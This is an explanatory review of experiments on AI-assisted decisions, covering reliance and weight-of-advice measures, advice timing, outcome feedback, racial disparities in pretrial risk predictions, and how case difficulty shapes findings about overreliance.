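# What laboratory studies of AI-assisted decisions can show: task difficulty, the timing of advice, score comparison and biased models

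## How these experiments work and what they measure

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing a model's recommendation or prediction. For example, a doctor might read a suggested diagnosis before settling on her own, or a loan officer might look at a risk score before deciding on a loan. Models make mistakes, so the quality of these decisions depends a good deal on whether people can tell good advice from bad. To test this, researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction give participants a series of cases whose answers the researchers already know, show them advice, and record what they do with it. Psychologists have used this method since the 1990s under the name "judge-advisor system". One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an estimate from an advisor, and may then revise the first estimate. In the newer studies, the advisor is software.

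### One participant's session

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, ran a study with a fairly standard layout. Their lay participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each answered thirty school science questions with two options apiece. One question asks whether three or four basic units of a DNA molecule encode a single amino acid. Suppose a participant picks four and rates her confidence. That first answer is her independent judgement. The screen then shows the model's answer, three, with a stated confidence of 85%, and she gives a final answer. She then receives outcome feedback, learning that three was right. Finally, she rates her trust in the model from 0 to 10 and goes on to the next question.

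She earns $1 for taking part and 10 cents for every correct final answer. This gives her very little financial incentive to weigh the advice well. People without help got 67% of these questions right and the model got 71%, so someone who always copied the model would expect to earn about 12 cents more over the whole session than someone who ignored it. Other researchers pay differently. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, gave everyone a flat $8 gift card, while Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, promised cinema vouchers to the five most accurate participants.

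The AI's answers to the science questions were simulated. For each question, a program drew a confidence between 50% and 95%, then gave the right answer with exactly that probability. Simulation lets researchers control how often the advice is wrong and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But the simulated errors fall at random across the questions, whereas a real model tends to fail on particular kinds of case, which an attentive user might learn to recognise. Srinivasan and Thomason later repeated the work with a real language model and report that their findings held.

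### The comparison arms

To test whether advice helps, most studies compare how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well people do with the model. Cao and colleagues asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 photographs of skin lesions as benign or cancerous, with advice from a neural network that the researchers had trained themselves. Participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% of the time with the network's advice. The network alone was right on 12 of the 15 photographs, or 80%. The advice therefore improved people's answers, but they were still less accurate than the network alone on these photographs.

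The 53% is the accuracy of the participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's advice on each photograph. No separate group worked without the network. Using first answers requires fewer participants than adding an unaided group, and it compares the same people on the same cases. But participants who know that help is coming may not try very hard at the first attempt, and in a study with outcome feedback they also learn as they go. A separate unaided group avoids both problems.

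Researchers use random assignment to compare versions of the design. Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw no figure for the network's confidence, and the other three saw it in different formats. The groups differed only by chance before the first photograph, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the display. Random assignment does not make the participants typical (they came from local newsletters and student mailing lists, with an average age of 26), nor does it make the 15 photographs typical.

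In a second task, Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of the model's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers did not randomly assign trust. It developed from each doctor's experience of the previous cases, and doctors who trust readily may also differ in skill or attention. The percentages therefore show that trust and acceptance are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

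### Counting reliance

When answers are either right or wrong, researchers mostly count what people do when their first answer differs from the advice. The switch rate is the share of these disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Srinivasan and Thomason measure overreliance as the switch rate when the advice is wrong, and underreliance as the share of disagreements in which the advice is right but the person does not switch, out of all disagreements in which the advice is right.

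In the skin-lesion study, participants made 750 judgements and initially disagreed with the network in 375. The network was wrong in 86 of those, and participants switched to its answer in 46, an overreliance rate of 53%. It was right in the other 289, and the published totals imply that participants switched in about half. They were therefore about as likely to switch when the network was wrong as when it was right. Their accuracy rose because the network was usually right when they disagreed with it, and the data give no evidence that they could spot its errors.

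Papers do not always use the same denominator when they measure "overreliance". *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as following incorrect advice, whatever the person thought first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how 22 experiments measured reliance, gives a formula that divides by all disagreements, including those in which the advice was right. The three versions give very different figures for the same 50 people.

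| What counts as overreliance | Out of | Skin-lesion study |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to wrong advice | Disagreements in which the advice was wrong | 46 of 86, or 53% |
| Switching to wrong advice | All disagreements | 46 of 375, or 12% |
| Ending on the wrong advice, whatever the first answer | All cases in which the advice was wrong | Between 104 and 110 of 150, or roughly 70% |

The bottom row is so high because it includes people who made the same mistake as the network before seeing its advice and stuck to it. It is doubtful that these people relied on the network at all. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer approach that leaves them out and reports two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people corrected a wrong first answer when given right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they kept a right first answer when given wrong advice. When there are only two options,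 these equal one minus Srinivasan and Thomason's underreliance and overreliance rates, respectively.

All the measures that use disagreements need a recorded first answer. An advice-first design, in which people see the advice before answering, doesn't provide one, so only the bottom row of the table can be used. The other measures need a judgement-first design, in which people answer, see the advice and may revise. Even then, participants' first answers determine which cases count as disagreements. If one version of a study makes people careless in their first answers, its overreliance rate will cover a different set of cases from the other version's rate, even though participants were randomly assigned.

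### Weight of advice

Many tasks ask for a number, such as a probability or a distance, and then a person can move part of the way. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes as the most common one in this line of research:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose a participant first estimates a 40% chance that a borrower will default, sees the model's estimate of 70%, and settles on 55%. She has moved 15 points out of a possible 30, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. If she had stayed at 40%, the weight would be 0, and if she had moved to 70%, it would be 1. A final answer of 30%, further from the advice than her first estimate, would give −0.33.

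A weight of 0.5, which splits the difference between the advice and one's own estimate, is right only if the two are equally reliable, as *Context of advice* points out. Many experiments do not report enough to tell whether they were. A high average weight may be sensible deference to a good model.

The measure is also too sensitive to small changes when the first answer and the advice nearly agree, because it divides by the gap between them. With a gap of 30 points, changing the final answer by one point changes the weight by about 0.03. If the first answer is 68% and the advice is 70%, the same change shifts the weight by 0.5. A final answer of 69% then gives a weight of 0.5, 71% gives 1.5, and 67% gives −0.5, though the three answers hardly differ and a participant might choose among them by rounding. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined, and keeping the first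 answer is the same as following the advice. This happened in 2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice.

Researchers usually drop the exact ties. They agree less on what to do with the extreme values:

- In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* the researchers moved every weight outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end, which affected 2.67% of observations.
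- In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer patients*, where clinicians estimated two-week survival, the researchers capped weights above 1.
- In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* they threw out weights above 2 or below −1.
- *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) has one summary that keeps only gaps of at least five units, and another that fits a single weight to all the answers together.

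The single fitted weight deals with this instability. The borrower above (gap 30, move 15) has a weight of 0.5, and the case with a first answer of 68% and a final answer of 71% (gap 2, move 3) has a weight of 1.5. Their plain average is 1, as if the participant had adopted the advice completely. The pooled fit instead multiplies each move by its gap, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared gaps. The result is (15 × 30 + 3 × 2) / (30² + 2²), or about 0.50, because the near-tie's small gap gives it almost no influence.

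Two mistakes are worth checking for in any paper. Some researchers use the absolute values of both differences, so a person who lowers an estimate from 40% to 25% after seeing advice of 70% scores +0.5 instead of −0.5. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would turn the borrower's 0.5 into 2.

Excluding trials where the advice is close to the participant's first answer can hide an effect of that advice. Schultze and colleagues had 27 students estimate distances between European capitals, then generated advice at set percentages above or below each student's first answer. When the advice was closest, only 5% away, students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. A weight of 0 does not capture this use of advice as confirmation. Average weights also varied with distance. They were low for very near advice, higher at moderate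 distances, and lower again for far advice. Two studies can therefore report different weights because one model's advice was further from people's first estimates.

### What a single result supports

A study has internal validity if what the researchers varied caused the difference they measured. External validity is how far the finding holds for other people, cases, models and settings. Random assignment helps with internal validity but adds little to external validity. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a single study is informative about one configuration.

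Summaries of this research often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that an effect exists. The skin-lesion study shows that people sometimes abandon a correct answer for wrong advice, since participants did so 46 times.

The evidence that participants switch to wrong advice 53% of the time is much weaker than the evidence that they do it at all. The network made only three errors in the 15 photographs, and most participants made one of those errors themselves, so 80 of the 86 disagreements in which the network was wrong came from two images. A different pair of images could have produced quite a different rate. Across the four displays of confidence, the rate ranged from 44% to 61%, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the display does not reduce overreliance. With about twenty such disagreements per group, however, a 17-point gap could easily arise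 by chance, and the display could still have a large effect that the study failed to find.

A claim that an effect will occur in a specific workplace, such as among the nurses at one dermatology clinic, requires the most evidence. The participants here had no medical training, spent about 20 minutes on the task and had no patient in front of them. Nurses might do better because they know more, or worse because they are busy, and the data don't favour either guess.

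Many experiments are, like this one, far removed from real work. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay users or crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Seven simulated the AI, and about ten set tasks unrelated to what the participants knew. Samples averaged 309 people, so size is less of a weakness than who takes part and what they have at stake. Twenty of the 22 at least partly used a judgement-first design, but that share may not represent the whole field, because the review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and most of those measures need a first answer. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026), a companion review by Raees, Khan and colleagues, concludes that researchers largely neglect realistic decision scenarios. In medicine, many designs that offer clinicians a second opinion disappoint outside controlled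 settings, according to *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025).

Four choices by the researcher can change the result of a laboratory study. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen examined choices like these using two prediction tasks, one on pretrial release and one on lending, each run under several conditions.

- **Difficulty of the cases.** Hard cases give people more reason to use the model and less chance of catching its errors.
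- **Timing of the advice.** An advice-first design exposes people to anchoring, the pull of a value seen early on the judgement that follows, while a judgement-first design makes them commit to an answer of their own.
- **Score comparison.** People who can see how often they and the model were right have grounds for deciding whom to follow, and people who cannot must guess.
- **A biased model.** When a model's errors systematically favour or harm one group or type of case, the experiment tests whether people correct a pattern, which is a different task from catching scattered mistakes.

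### Why rules on human oversight depend on this evidence

Lawmakers have begun to rely on people to catch a model's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of July 2026). Providers must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also explain that it would be hard to prove in a real office because, for many decisions under oversight, nobody can establish what the right outcome would have been. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, which is a large part of why laboratory results carry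 so much weight in this debate.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of this research. There is still time to add such references. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest in preparation. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

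## The same prediction task under different designs

Experiments on AI advice usually differ from one another in participants, cases, model and layout, so it is hard to trace a difference in their results to any one design choice. A cleaner method is to keep the cases and the model fixed and randomly assign people to different versions of the task. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, did this in March 2019 with six versions. Their models were small statistical ones, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the difficulties in interpreting them remain because newer studies use the same designs.

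### Six versions of one task

The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. After exclusions, 1,156 did a pretrial task, estimating the chance that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and 732 did a lending task, estimating the chance that a borrower would default. Everyone judged 40 cases from a pool of 300 and answered in steps of ten, from 0% to 100%. The cases were real, and their outcomes were on record because courts had released all of the defendants and a lender had granted all of the loans.

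The pretrial model used five facts: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and missed court dates. Participants saw those facts plus the defendant's race and gender. Random assignment put each participant in one of six arms, with 174 to 210 people per arm in the pretrial task and 112 to 131 in the lending task:

- Unaided: the case description alone.
- Advice-first: the description with the model's percentage beside it.
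- Advice as the default: the same, with the model's percentage already filled in as the answer.
- Advice with an explanation: the same as advice-first, plus the facts that had pushed the model's estimate up or down.
- Advice with outcome feedback: the same as advice-first, but after each answer the participant learned how the case had ended.
- Judgement-first: the participant answered from the description, then saw the model's percentage and answered again.

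Participants earned $2 plus a bonus that depended on their Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. In the version that Green and Chen used, higher is better:

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A predicted default risk of 30% scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the borrower repays and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Each case paid five cents times the score.

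Because the error is squared, participants do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a participant believes that the chance of default is 30%. If she answers 30%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she answers 0%, she can expect 0.70, and if she answers 50%, she gets 0.75 whatever happens. In general, a participant who believes the chance is *q* and answers *p* can expect 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The sums were small, though. Over all 40 pretrial cases, the gap between the average unaided participant and the model was worth about 11 cents.

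### How much of the model's advantage people picked up

Green and Chen express each arm's result as a gain, the share of the distance between unaided people and the model that the design covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with the design} - \text{unaided score}}{\text{model's score} - \text{unaided score}}$$

In the pretrial task, unaided participants scored 0.750, the judgement-first arm 0.782 and the model 0.803. The gain from judgement-first is (0.782 − 0.750) / (0.803 − 0.750), or about 0.60. The gains below are the published figures, which differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores.

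| | Pretrial score | Pretrial gain | Loans score | Loans gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Advice with outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Advice-first | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Judgement-first | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

In both tasks, participants given a pre-filled answer or an explanation performed better than those without aid, but Green and Chen could not distinguish the results of either group from those of the plain advice-first arm. No arm performed as well as the model, although everyone who saw the model's advice could have copied it.

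The evidence that judgement-first works better than advice-first is weak. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two designs were equally good, was 0.041 in the pretrial task and 0.019 in the lending task. Green and Chen compared advice-first with four other ways of giving advice, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125. Their effect sizes and p-values are also consistent with a test that counts every prediction as a separate observation. Forty answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than such a test implies. However, judgement-first had the highest score of the five advice designs in both tasks. The evidence that outcome feedback does harm is much stronger, with p-values below one in a million for the pretrial task and one in ten thousand for the lending task.

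A gain of 0.60 also takes less skill than it seems to. Of the 300 defendants in the pool, 32.3% broke the terms of their release. Someone who ignored every description and answered 30% each time would score about 0.781, a gain of 0.58. In the lending pool, where 26% defaulted, the same answer would score 0.806, higher than the advice-first arm. Unaided participants scored lower than this constant answer, so a person could close most of the gap with the model just by learning the average risk and answering close to it every time.

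Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reran the unaided and judgement-first arms with new participants, the same 300 defendants and the same model. Unaided people scored 0.719, judgement-first people 0.770 and the model 0.802, which makes the gain 0.61, very close to the original 0.60. But the unaided score was 0.031 lower than in the original study, a drop about as large as the improvement from the judgement-first design in 2019. Comparing raw scores across studies would therefore be a mistake even when the cases are identical. The rerun had no advice-first arm, so it provides no further evidence on the timing of advice.

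The measured gain depends on the choice of score too. Noti and Chen also report a linear score, which is one minus the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. By that score the gain is only 0.42. But the linear score does not reward participants for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. A participant who answered 0% for every defendant would score 0.677, higher than the model's 0.603.

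### People learned from the advice on earlier cases

In the judgement-first arm, participants gave their first answer from the same screen that unaided participants saw. Their first answers were still better than those of unaided participants, scoring 0.772 against 0.750 in the pretrial task and 0.799 against 0.757 in the lending task. About two-thirds of the total improvement in the pretrial task, and three-quarters in the lending task, came before participants saw the advice on that case.

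Green and Chen attribute this to training, meaning that people learned something from the advice on earlier cases and used it on later ones. The timing supports this explanation, since first answers improved over the 40 cases in the pretrial task and improved sharply after the first case in the lending task. People can correct their idea of how often borrowers default after seeing a single percentage from the model, but they can hardly learn much from it about which borrowers default, so in the lending task they probably learned about the general level of risk. The rerun fits this reading, because the spread of first answers in the judgement-first arm was much closer to the spread of the model's predictions than the spread of unaided answers was.

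Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, found something similar when they randomly assigned people to seven versions of a task that involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend. One version showed people a model's prediction after their first answer, and another gave outcome feedback without a model. They found little evidence that the version affected the quality of people's judgements, but it did affect how inclined people were overall to rate defendants as likely to reoffend.

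This learning is a problem for any study that uses first answers in place of a separate unaided group, as Cao and colleagues did with the skin-lesion photographs. If Green and Chen had done so, the pretrial gain from judgement-first would have been (0.782 − 0.772) / (0.803 − 0.772), or about 0.32 instead of 0.60. Removing outcome feedback does not solve the problem, because participants in this arm learned without ever finding out how a case had ended.

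It also does not explain the judgement-first arm's advantage over the advice-first arm. People in the advice-first arm saw just as much advice and presumably learned from it too, but they recorded no first answers that could show this learning. People in the judgement-first arm committed to a view of their own and also got a second attempt at every case. Green and Chen had no arm in which people answered twice without advice, so they cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

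Recording participants' first answers lets researchers see where advice made them worse. Noti and Chen reanalyzed the 2019 pretrial data and found that the first answer was strictly closer to the outcome than the model's prediction in 36% of cases. In 32% of those cases, the participant's answer got worse after the advice, or roughly one answer in nine overall. A closer first answer doesn't necessarily mean the participant knew better than the model. Anyone who answers 20% where the model predicts 30% will be closer whenever the defendant complies, and most defendants did.

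### Outcome feedback pushed answers to the extremes

In the pretrial task, telling participants how each case ended removed almost all the benefit of the advice. In the arm with this feedback, 42.9% of answers matched the model's on the first case, before any feedback, compared with an average of 26.4% over the other 39 cases. Participants' answers moved towards 0% and 100%. Answers of exactly 0% became 1.8 times as common after the first case in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the lending task.

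The form of the feedback probably explains this. A defendant either complies or does not, so a sensible estimate of 30% never matches the outcome the participant later sees. Many people seem to have concluded that they should guess the outcome instead of estimating its chance. Guessing leads to a worse Brier score on average. If the chance really is 30%, answering 0% lowers the expected score from 0.79 to 0.70.

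The result should not count against outcome feedback in general. In the school science task from the previous section, every question had a right answer and the feedback took the same form as the participant's own answer, so the feedback did not push people towards overconfident percentages. When participants predict probabilities, a researcher could report outcomes in batches, for example how many of the last twenty defendants complied. Neither Green and Chen nor Duan and colleagues tried that.

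### A racial disparity measured from two starting points

Green and Chen also asked whether the model's advice affected judgements of black and white defendants differently, as they had found in an earlier study. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared unaided and advice-first groups, 554 people in all, on similar pretrial cases. When the model's prediction was higher than the unaided average, it had a stronger upward influence on answers about black defendants (0.68) than on answers about white ones (0.54).

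Influence here is a version of the weight of advice. In the six-arm experiment, the judgement-first arm had the smallest racial disparity in influence. Where the model's prediction was above the starting point, influence in the advice-first arm was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a difference of 0.38. In the judgement-first arm the difference was 0.07, which Green and Chen report as a reduction of 81.5%.

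The two figures measure slightly different things. In the judgement-first arm, the starting point is the participant's own first answer. The advice-first arm has no first answers, so Green and Chen used the average answer that unaided participants gave to the same case. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose unaided participants put the risk at 30% on average for both a white defendant and a black defendant, while the model puts it at 40% for the white defendant and 50% for the black defendant. One participant has learned from earlier cases that risks are lower than most people think, so her own estimate is 25% for both. She then moves exactly halfway to the model's estimate each time, to 32.5% and 37.5%.

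The influence is 0.5 for both defendants when measured from her own view, so there is no disparity. When measured from the unaided average, it is 2.5/10 = 0.25 for the white defendant and 7.5/20, or about 0.38, for the black one. The same behaviour therefore yields a disparity in one arm and none in the other. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2019, but the learning in the judgement-first arm makes it a real possibility, so the 81.5% is not safe to quote as an effect of the design.

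Another measure in the same paper avoids the problem because it needs no starting point. It compares how far people's final answers lay above or below the model's prediction, on average, for black and white defendants. The gap between the two groups was 2.3 percentage points with advice-first, 4.1 with outcome feedback and 0.6 with judgement-first, so there is still reason to think that judgement-first narrowed the disparity. It is less clear whether participants were reacting to race itself. In the earlier experiment, Green and Chen found that race had no significant association with these deviations once they accounted for factors such as age and criminal record. People were raising their estimates because of facts already included in the model's prediction, and black defendants had longer records on average.

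### A later experiment with a different result

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, directly compared advice-first and judgement-first designs, again on Mechanical Turk. Their 531 participants predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts would be rearrested within three years, giving both a percentage and a yes-or-no answer. In the first 14 cases, which were practice, participants were told the outcome and saw no model prediction. In the next 25 cases, 260 participants saw the model's percentage at once, while the other 271 answered before seeing it and could then revise.

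Final estimates were on average 13.3 points from the model's in the judgement-first group and 16.1 points in the advice-first group. If people anchored on the model's percentage, the advice-first group should have ended up closer, because they saw it at once. The judgement-first group's first answers, given before they saw the model's estimate, were 18.8 points away, so seeing the advice first still brought people nearer to the model than having no advice.

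Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own view felt freer to accept the model's, while those who saw the advice at once wanted to show that they were not just copying. They did not test this. The layout may also have contributed. The revision screen showed participants their earlier estimate alongside the model's, which invites compromise, and 11% of the judgement-first group split the difference every time. The experiment shows that any anchoring in the advice-first group was weaker than the combined effect of a second attempt and a visible first answer, but not that anchoring was absent. Experiments that vary only the order of advice and judgement are better tests of anchoring.

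Being closer to the model did not make people more accurate. Yes-or-no answers were right 57.6% of the time with judgement-first and 57.4% with advice-first. With more than 6,000 answers in each group, a true difference of much more than two points is unlikely, though this does not account for each person having given 25 answers. Answering "no" every time would have been right in about 58% of cases, slightly better than either group.

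Fogliato and colleagues timed every case and found that participants spent an average of 15 seconds on each, with a median of 10. The usual measures of effort would have missed this speed, because Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 46.7 minutes per participant and the survey itself took 28, while the 40 cases took about 11 minutes in the advice-first design and 15 in the judgement-first design. On average, a single case took up 12% of a participant's time on the cases, probably because people had wandered off. The anchoring result did not change when the researchers dropped all answers given in under three, five or ten seconds, so haste alone does not explain it. But the haste does limit what either design can show about people who study a file before deciding.

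The racial disparity did not replicate. Fogliato and colleagues measured the model's influence both from each person's own first answer and from averages per case, the two starting points Green and Chen had used. Neither method showed a stronger upward pull for black defendants. This is weaker evidence against the original finding than it sounds, because they had decided in advance to count only p-values below 0.001 and they report only whether each result met that threshold. The disparity of 0.68 against 0.54 in *Disparate Interactions*, with a p-value of 0.02, would have failed the same test. Lawson et al. (2024) reviewed 21 articles on instruments in actual use and found no strong evidence that these instruments widen disparities.

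### What could explain the clash

The two experiments look alike, but they differ in at least eight ways that could matter.

| | 2019 pretrial task | 2021 rearrest task | Tested in either study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice cases with outcomes | None described | 14 | No |
| Overall rate of the outcome | No mention of telling participants | Participants told it was 42% | No |
| Race among the model's inputs | No | Yes | No |
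| First answer shown again at revision | Not described | Yes | No |
| Answer scale | Steps of ten points | Steps of one point, plus yes or no | Partly, in a pilot |
| Bonus | Up to $2, by Brier score | Up to $5, about half by Brier score and half by yes-or-no accuracy | Partly, in a pilot |
| Measure of accuracy | Brier score | Mainly yes-or-no accuracy | No |
| p-value needed for a finding | Below 0.05 | Below 0.001 | Readers can check |

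The pilot's 50 participants received a flat $10 with no accuracy bonus, and chose among ten bands instead of using a fine slider. Participants who gave their own judgement first again ended closer to the model's estimate, 9 points away compared with 12 for the others. So neither the bonus nor the fine scale is needed to produce this result, but the pilot is too small to tell whether they affect accuracy.

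Fogliato and colleagues included race in their model, which could help explain the failed replication. They included it because every model they built without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to black ones. If a model has that flaw, participants who predict higher risk than the model for black defendants and lower risk for white ones may partly be correcting its error. Green and Chen left race out but describe their model as well calibrated, meaning that its percentages matched how often the outcome occurred, so it may not have had the flaw. Running both kinds of model on the same cases would show whether including race made the difference.

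The differences in the last two rows of the table could explain much of the disagreement about accuracy, even if people behaved the same way. Green and Chen's advantage for judgement-first (p = 0.041 and 0.019) would not have counted as a finding under the 0.001 standard either. The measures also respond to different things. In the 2021 study, advice barely changed yes-or-no answers, so its timing could hardly have affected their accuracy. Accuracy in the judgement-first group went from 56.7% before the advice to 57.6% after it, which was not a significant change.

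Fogliato and colleagues also compared how well the two groups' percentages ranked people, using the probability that someone who was rearrested got a higher estimate than someone who was not. Again they found no significant difference. But lowering all of a participant's estimates by ten points can improve her Brier score a good deal without changing the ranking. If judgement-first mainly helps people find the right general level of risk, the benefit would show up in Brier scores but not in the 2021 measures. Fogliato and colleagues released their data, so anyone could calculate the Brier scores for both groups.

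Practice and being told the 42% rate should both leave people with less to learn from the model, because they already know the general level of risk. Fogliato and colleagues saw no improvement in accuracy over the course of the survey, whereas Green and Chen did. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Fogliato and colleagues' participants still put the average risk at 50.4% after being told it was 42%. A researcher could test it by telling a random half of participants the overall rate and checking whether the advantage of judgement-first shrinks.

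## Choosing how hard the cases are

Green and Chen kept the cases the same and changed other parts of the design. Changing the cases can matter just as much, because advice that helps people on one set of questions can harm them on another. Researchers usually describe the choice of cases in terms of difficulty, but they use that word for at least four different things.

### What makes a case hard

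A case may count as hard because people working alone often get it wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on questions from nine sources. On questions from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language and reasoning tasks, individuals got 24% right and the model got 62%.

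A case may also be hard for the model but easy for people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how uneven AI abilities are: language models have failed to count the letters in common words. A researcher who wants hard cases therefore has to decide whether they should be hard for people, for the model or for both.

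Difficulty can also mean effort. Anyone patient enough can find the way out of a large maze, but it takes a while, and so does checking whether a model has picked the right exit. The effort of checking depends on what the model shows as well as on the case, since an answer with the route drawn on the maze is much easier to check than one that only names an exit.

Nobody can do well at some tasks, such as predicting whether a released defendant will be arrested again. The outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet, so extra skill or time can improve predictions only to a limited extent.

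These differences matter most when the model is wrong. A participant can catch an error in a maze by spending more time on it, but she can catch one in a general-knowledge question only if she knows something about the answer. She cannot reliably catch a wrong forecast. So two researchers could both report overreliance on "hard cases" and be describing quite different behaviour.

### How researchers select cases

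Most researchers avoid cases on which people can only guess and cases that everyone gets right, because advice cannot improve a perfect score. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI models. They chose tasks that people get right 60–70% of the time without help: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. The AI models were decision trees, simple models that sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, or 70%.

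With cases selected this way, the experiment cannot show what people do with a model far better or far worse than they are. The model is at most ten points better than the average person, so an average person who copied all its answers would gain at most ten points. An average of 65% can also come from very different mixtures of cases. People might be right 65% of the time on every case, or 95% of the time on half the cases and 35% on the other half. In the second mixture, most people could reject wrong advice on the easy half without much thought, and most would get the hard half wrong on their own.

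In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) first tested their mazes on six people. They dropped small mazes that any of the six got wrong, and medium and large mazes that all six got right. With so few testers, a maze that 90% of people can solve has a roughly even chance of staying in the study, because the chance that all six solve it is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

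*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter filter. Participants in this Munich study read short biographies and named each person's profession. To measure overreliance, the researchers needed biographies that their model got wrong. They picked 30, had 12 volunteers answer without advice, and dropped the 11 biographies for which the volunteers' most common answer matched the model's. This makes the measure cleaner, because people who accept the wrong advice in the remaining cases would mostly have answered differently on their own. But it also removes the errors that people tend to share with the model, which a human overseer is least likely to catch.

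Xu and colleagues left one set of short factual questions out of their main analysis because the model got 98.3% of them right, with three errors in 180 questions. That is sensible for an experiment, since researchers can learn little about overreliance from three errors. But an organisation choosing a system would probably like that accuracy, so the settings that are hardest to study may be common in practice.

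### The same behaviour can help or harm

Suppose people answer questions with two options, and their errors are independent of the model's. When they disagree with the model, they follow it half the time, whether it is right or wrong. On easy cases, people alone are right 95% of the time and the model 90%. On hard cases, people alone are right 55% of the time and the model 80%. For 2,000 cases of each kind, the numbers are as follows.

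| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,710 | 880 |
| Only the person right | 190 | 220 |
| Only the model right | 90 | 720 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 180 |
| Right answers lost by following the model | 95 | 110 |
| Right answers gained by following the model | 45 | 360 |
| Accuracy without advice | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy with advice | 92.5% | 67.5% |

A researcher would conclude that the advice harms people if the study used only the easy cases, and that it helps a great deal if the study used only the hard ones. Yet people treated the advice the same way in both sets. Their switch rate was 50% in each, as were their rates of overreliance and underreliance among disagreements.

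The general rule is simple. If people are right with probability *h*, the model with probability *m*, and people follow the model in a share *s* of disagreements regardless of whether it is right, then

$$\text{accuracy with advice} = h + s\,(m - h)$$

The advice helps if the model is better than the person and harms if it is worse. This is true even if their errors are not independent. If people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, for example, they disagree less often, but the gains minus the losses still equal *s*(*m* − *h*).

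People who follow blindly in this way can never beat both the model and their own unaided accuracy, because their accuracy always lies between *h* and *m*. To do better, they have to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose they do this moderately well, following the model in 70% of disagreements when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. On the easy cases they gain 63 right answers and lose 57, so their accuracy rises to 95.3%, slightly better than either the person or the model alone. On the hard cases they gain 504 and lose 66, so their accuracy rises to 76.9%, far better than they would do alone but still worse than the model's 80%. Again the behaviour is identical, but a researcher who asks whether the person and model together beat each of them alone would get opposite answers.

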